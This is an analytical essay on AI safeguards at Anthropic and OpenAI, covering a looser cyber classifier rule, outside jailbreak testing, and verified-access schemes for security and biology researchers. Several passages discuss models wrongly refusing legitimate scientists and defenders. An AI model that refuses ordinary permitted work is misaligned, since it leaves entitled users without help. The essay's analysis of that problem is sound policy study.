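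The cybersecurity change came with Fable 5.1. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, test a system by attacking it, or look for flaws in compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

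A looser rule and a better classifier both reduce the number of interruptions, but only the better classifier does so without giving attackers anything. Let v be the share of the old interventions that concerned finding vulnerabilities, and suppose that all of those have stopped and users' requests are otherwise the same. The reduction in the remaining interventions is then

reduction = 1 − 0.4 / (1 − v)

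If v was 20%, interventions on everything else fell by half. If v was 50%, they fell by only 20%, and if v was 60%, the classifier didn't improve at all. Anthropic hasn't published v, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 60% came from better sorting.

Anthropic's use of "false positive" adds to the confusion. Its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. The release announcement says the safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, partly because finding vulnerabilities is now allowed, although the old filter blocked much of that work on purpose. Many of those requests came from legitimate users, and for them the change corrects a real error. Some will come from criminals looking for a way into a company. Answering such a criminal used to count as missed misuse and now counts as correct. A developer that loosens its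 rules can therefore report fewer false positives and less missed misuse while the classifier performs exactly as before.

The looser rule may still be a good decision. Defenders find flaws to fix them, and an attacker who learns of a flaw still has to write an exploit, which the safeguards continue to block. Anthropic also didn't relax everything. The system card describes a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has greater cyber capabilities, and Anthropic expects these safeguards to trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

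Judging either change properly would require running the old and new filters on the same harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and publishing the share each missed. For biology, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no rate, so the 85% could have come with no increase in missed harm or a substantial one.

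There is more evidence for the cyber safeguards. Anthropic tested them itself, commissioned tests from two outside organisations and used automated tests by Gray Swan. It reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the worst grade on its scale. The testers could still have missed one, and the safeguards could still allow less severe jailbreaks or harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak.

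### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Better classifiers can prevent most wrongful refusals of people who ask about symptoms or homework. They help a virologist much less, because her legitimate question may be identical to one a malicious user would ask. Verified access, also called trusted access, addresses this by loosening safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

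Both companies run separate schemes for cybersecurity and for biology. The table summarises the ones whose terms are clearest.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Access is for defensive work |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards suited to professional research | All other safeguards remain |
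| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a suitable mission | OpenAI's main models for the biology work in the approved application | Any other use, and OpenAI's most capable biology model |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that already have a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Anything linked to weapons or other acute risks |

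Anthropic's schemes have grown quickly. In April, Project Glasswing gave a small group of defenders the company's strongest model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says this gave them time to fix flaws before similar models reached attackers. In early September, the Cyber Verification Program covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, and the life-sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants with the US government's help. By mid-November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the company's newest and most capable model.

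Verification through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form requires applicants to prove who they are and that they may act for their organisation, and to describe research that fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics, public-health work and supervised teaching. On the form, the organisation also confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against malicious insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or a break-in. Researchers who need OpenAI's most capable biology model have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

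OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It continues to monitor what researchers do after approving them for special access.

The terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are less clear. Liu, a user who applied to Anthropic's cyber scheme, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that it is similar to OpenAI's, in which he had already enrolled. If he enrolled as an individual, OpenAI's cyber scheme is open to some people who could not apply for its biology scheme, which requires an organisation.

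### What identity adds

The main argument for verified access is that identity provides information that the text of a request lacks. In terms of odds,

odds of harm given text and identity = odds of harm given identity × L

where L is how many times more common the text is among harmful requests than among legitimate ones. Suppose that a question about a virus has L = 100. All the figures here are invented. If one request in 100,000 from ordinary accounts is harmful, the chance that this one is harmful is about 0.1%. If verified laboratories send one harmful request in 10 million, the same words from a laboratory have about a 0.001% chance of being harmful.

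If missing a harmful request is 9,999 times as bad as wrongly refusing a legitimate one, the system should block any request with more than a 0.01% chance of being misuse. It should then block the request from the ordinary account and answer the same request from the laboratory. A filter that reads only the text would treat both alike and be wrong about one of them, so verifying users can reduce both missed misuse and wrongful refusals.

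The argument could fail because a specialist with a laboratory can do more with a dangerous answer than a novice can. If a malicious specialist could do 100 times as much damage, the threshold for laboratories in the example drops to about 0.0001%, and the system should refuse them as well. Verification justifies looser safeguards only if it lowers the chance of malice by more than it raises the damage a malicious user could do. Experts might gain less from an answer because they already know most of it, but developers can't assume so, because Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

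Verification also helps because an approved user has more to lose than an anonymous one. OpenAI can withdraw access without a refund, and most customers must cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if they break the terms.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and shut-out laboratories

A credential proves that someone is a scientist, not that they have good intentions. The people in Anthropic's five misuse cases were working scientists, and some might have passed a check on their profession. OpenAI's insider controls respond to this risk by requiring the organisation to monitor its own staff. The organisation mostly vouches for these controls itself, although OpenAI can demand documents.

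Those controls don't help if the institution itself is the threat. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A laboratory in such a programme could have a respectable mission, background checks and a named security lead. The developer then needs outside information about the institution, which is one reason to involve a government in the vetting, as Anthropic has done.

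Stolen accounts are a more ordinary danger. The 24-hour rule limits the damage only after the customer notices the theft. The developer may detect it independently by comparing the account's activity with the approved application, which requires monitoring that activity. If a laboratory has permission for cancer diagnostics and someone uses its account to ask about making a toxin, the request is suspicious even if it would be normal from another customer.

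That raises a privacy objection, because Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data by default for Mythos models, for safety monitoring, and a drug company's prompts may describe compounds it hasn't patented. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also warns of possible government visibility, citing a White House framework under which companies share models with officials before release. That framework covers models, not customers' conversations, so it doesn't establish that officials can read the logs.

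Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system runs automated checks on data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but it weakens the defence against insiders, because a dishonest institution would be reviewing its own misuse. Verified access to the most dangerous subjects seems to require some loss of privacy, and it would be reasonable for the developer to do the human review for those subjects only.

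Verification is also harder for small organisations and individuals. A large drug company already has a compliance department, but a three-person laboratory may be unable to separate privileged duties or pay for background checks. An independent security researcher may have no organisation to name. OpenAI's special access programme directs applicants to their account representative, and a small customer may not have one.

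Access also depends on a user's country. In June, Anthropic announced that it would extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but in September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. A public-health laboratory in a poor country could have to respond to an outbreak with a weaker model than its American counterpart, for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

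Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. The subscriptions help with cost, but the announcement doesn't promise that they come with looser biology safeguards. A more direct remedy would be for a university or health ministry to run the required controls for the small laboratories it supervises, so that each doesn't need its own security lead.

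Developers could reply that some exclusion is acceptable while they learn to vet people, since a mistaken approval could contribute to a catastrophe, while wrongly rejected applicants can still use a fairly capable model. This is a strong reason for caution about virology or toxicology, but a weaker one for routine security work, where delay leaves flaws unfixed. Rejected scientists can also turn to open-weight models. If enough of them do, the safeguards on commercial models will prevent more research, and developers will have less chance to notice the few users who mean harm.
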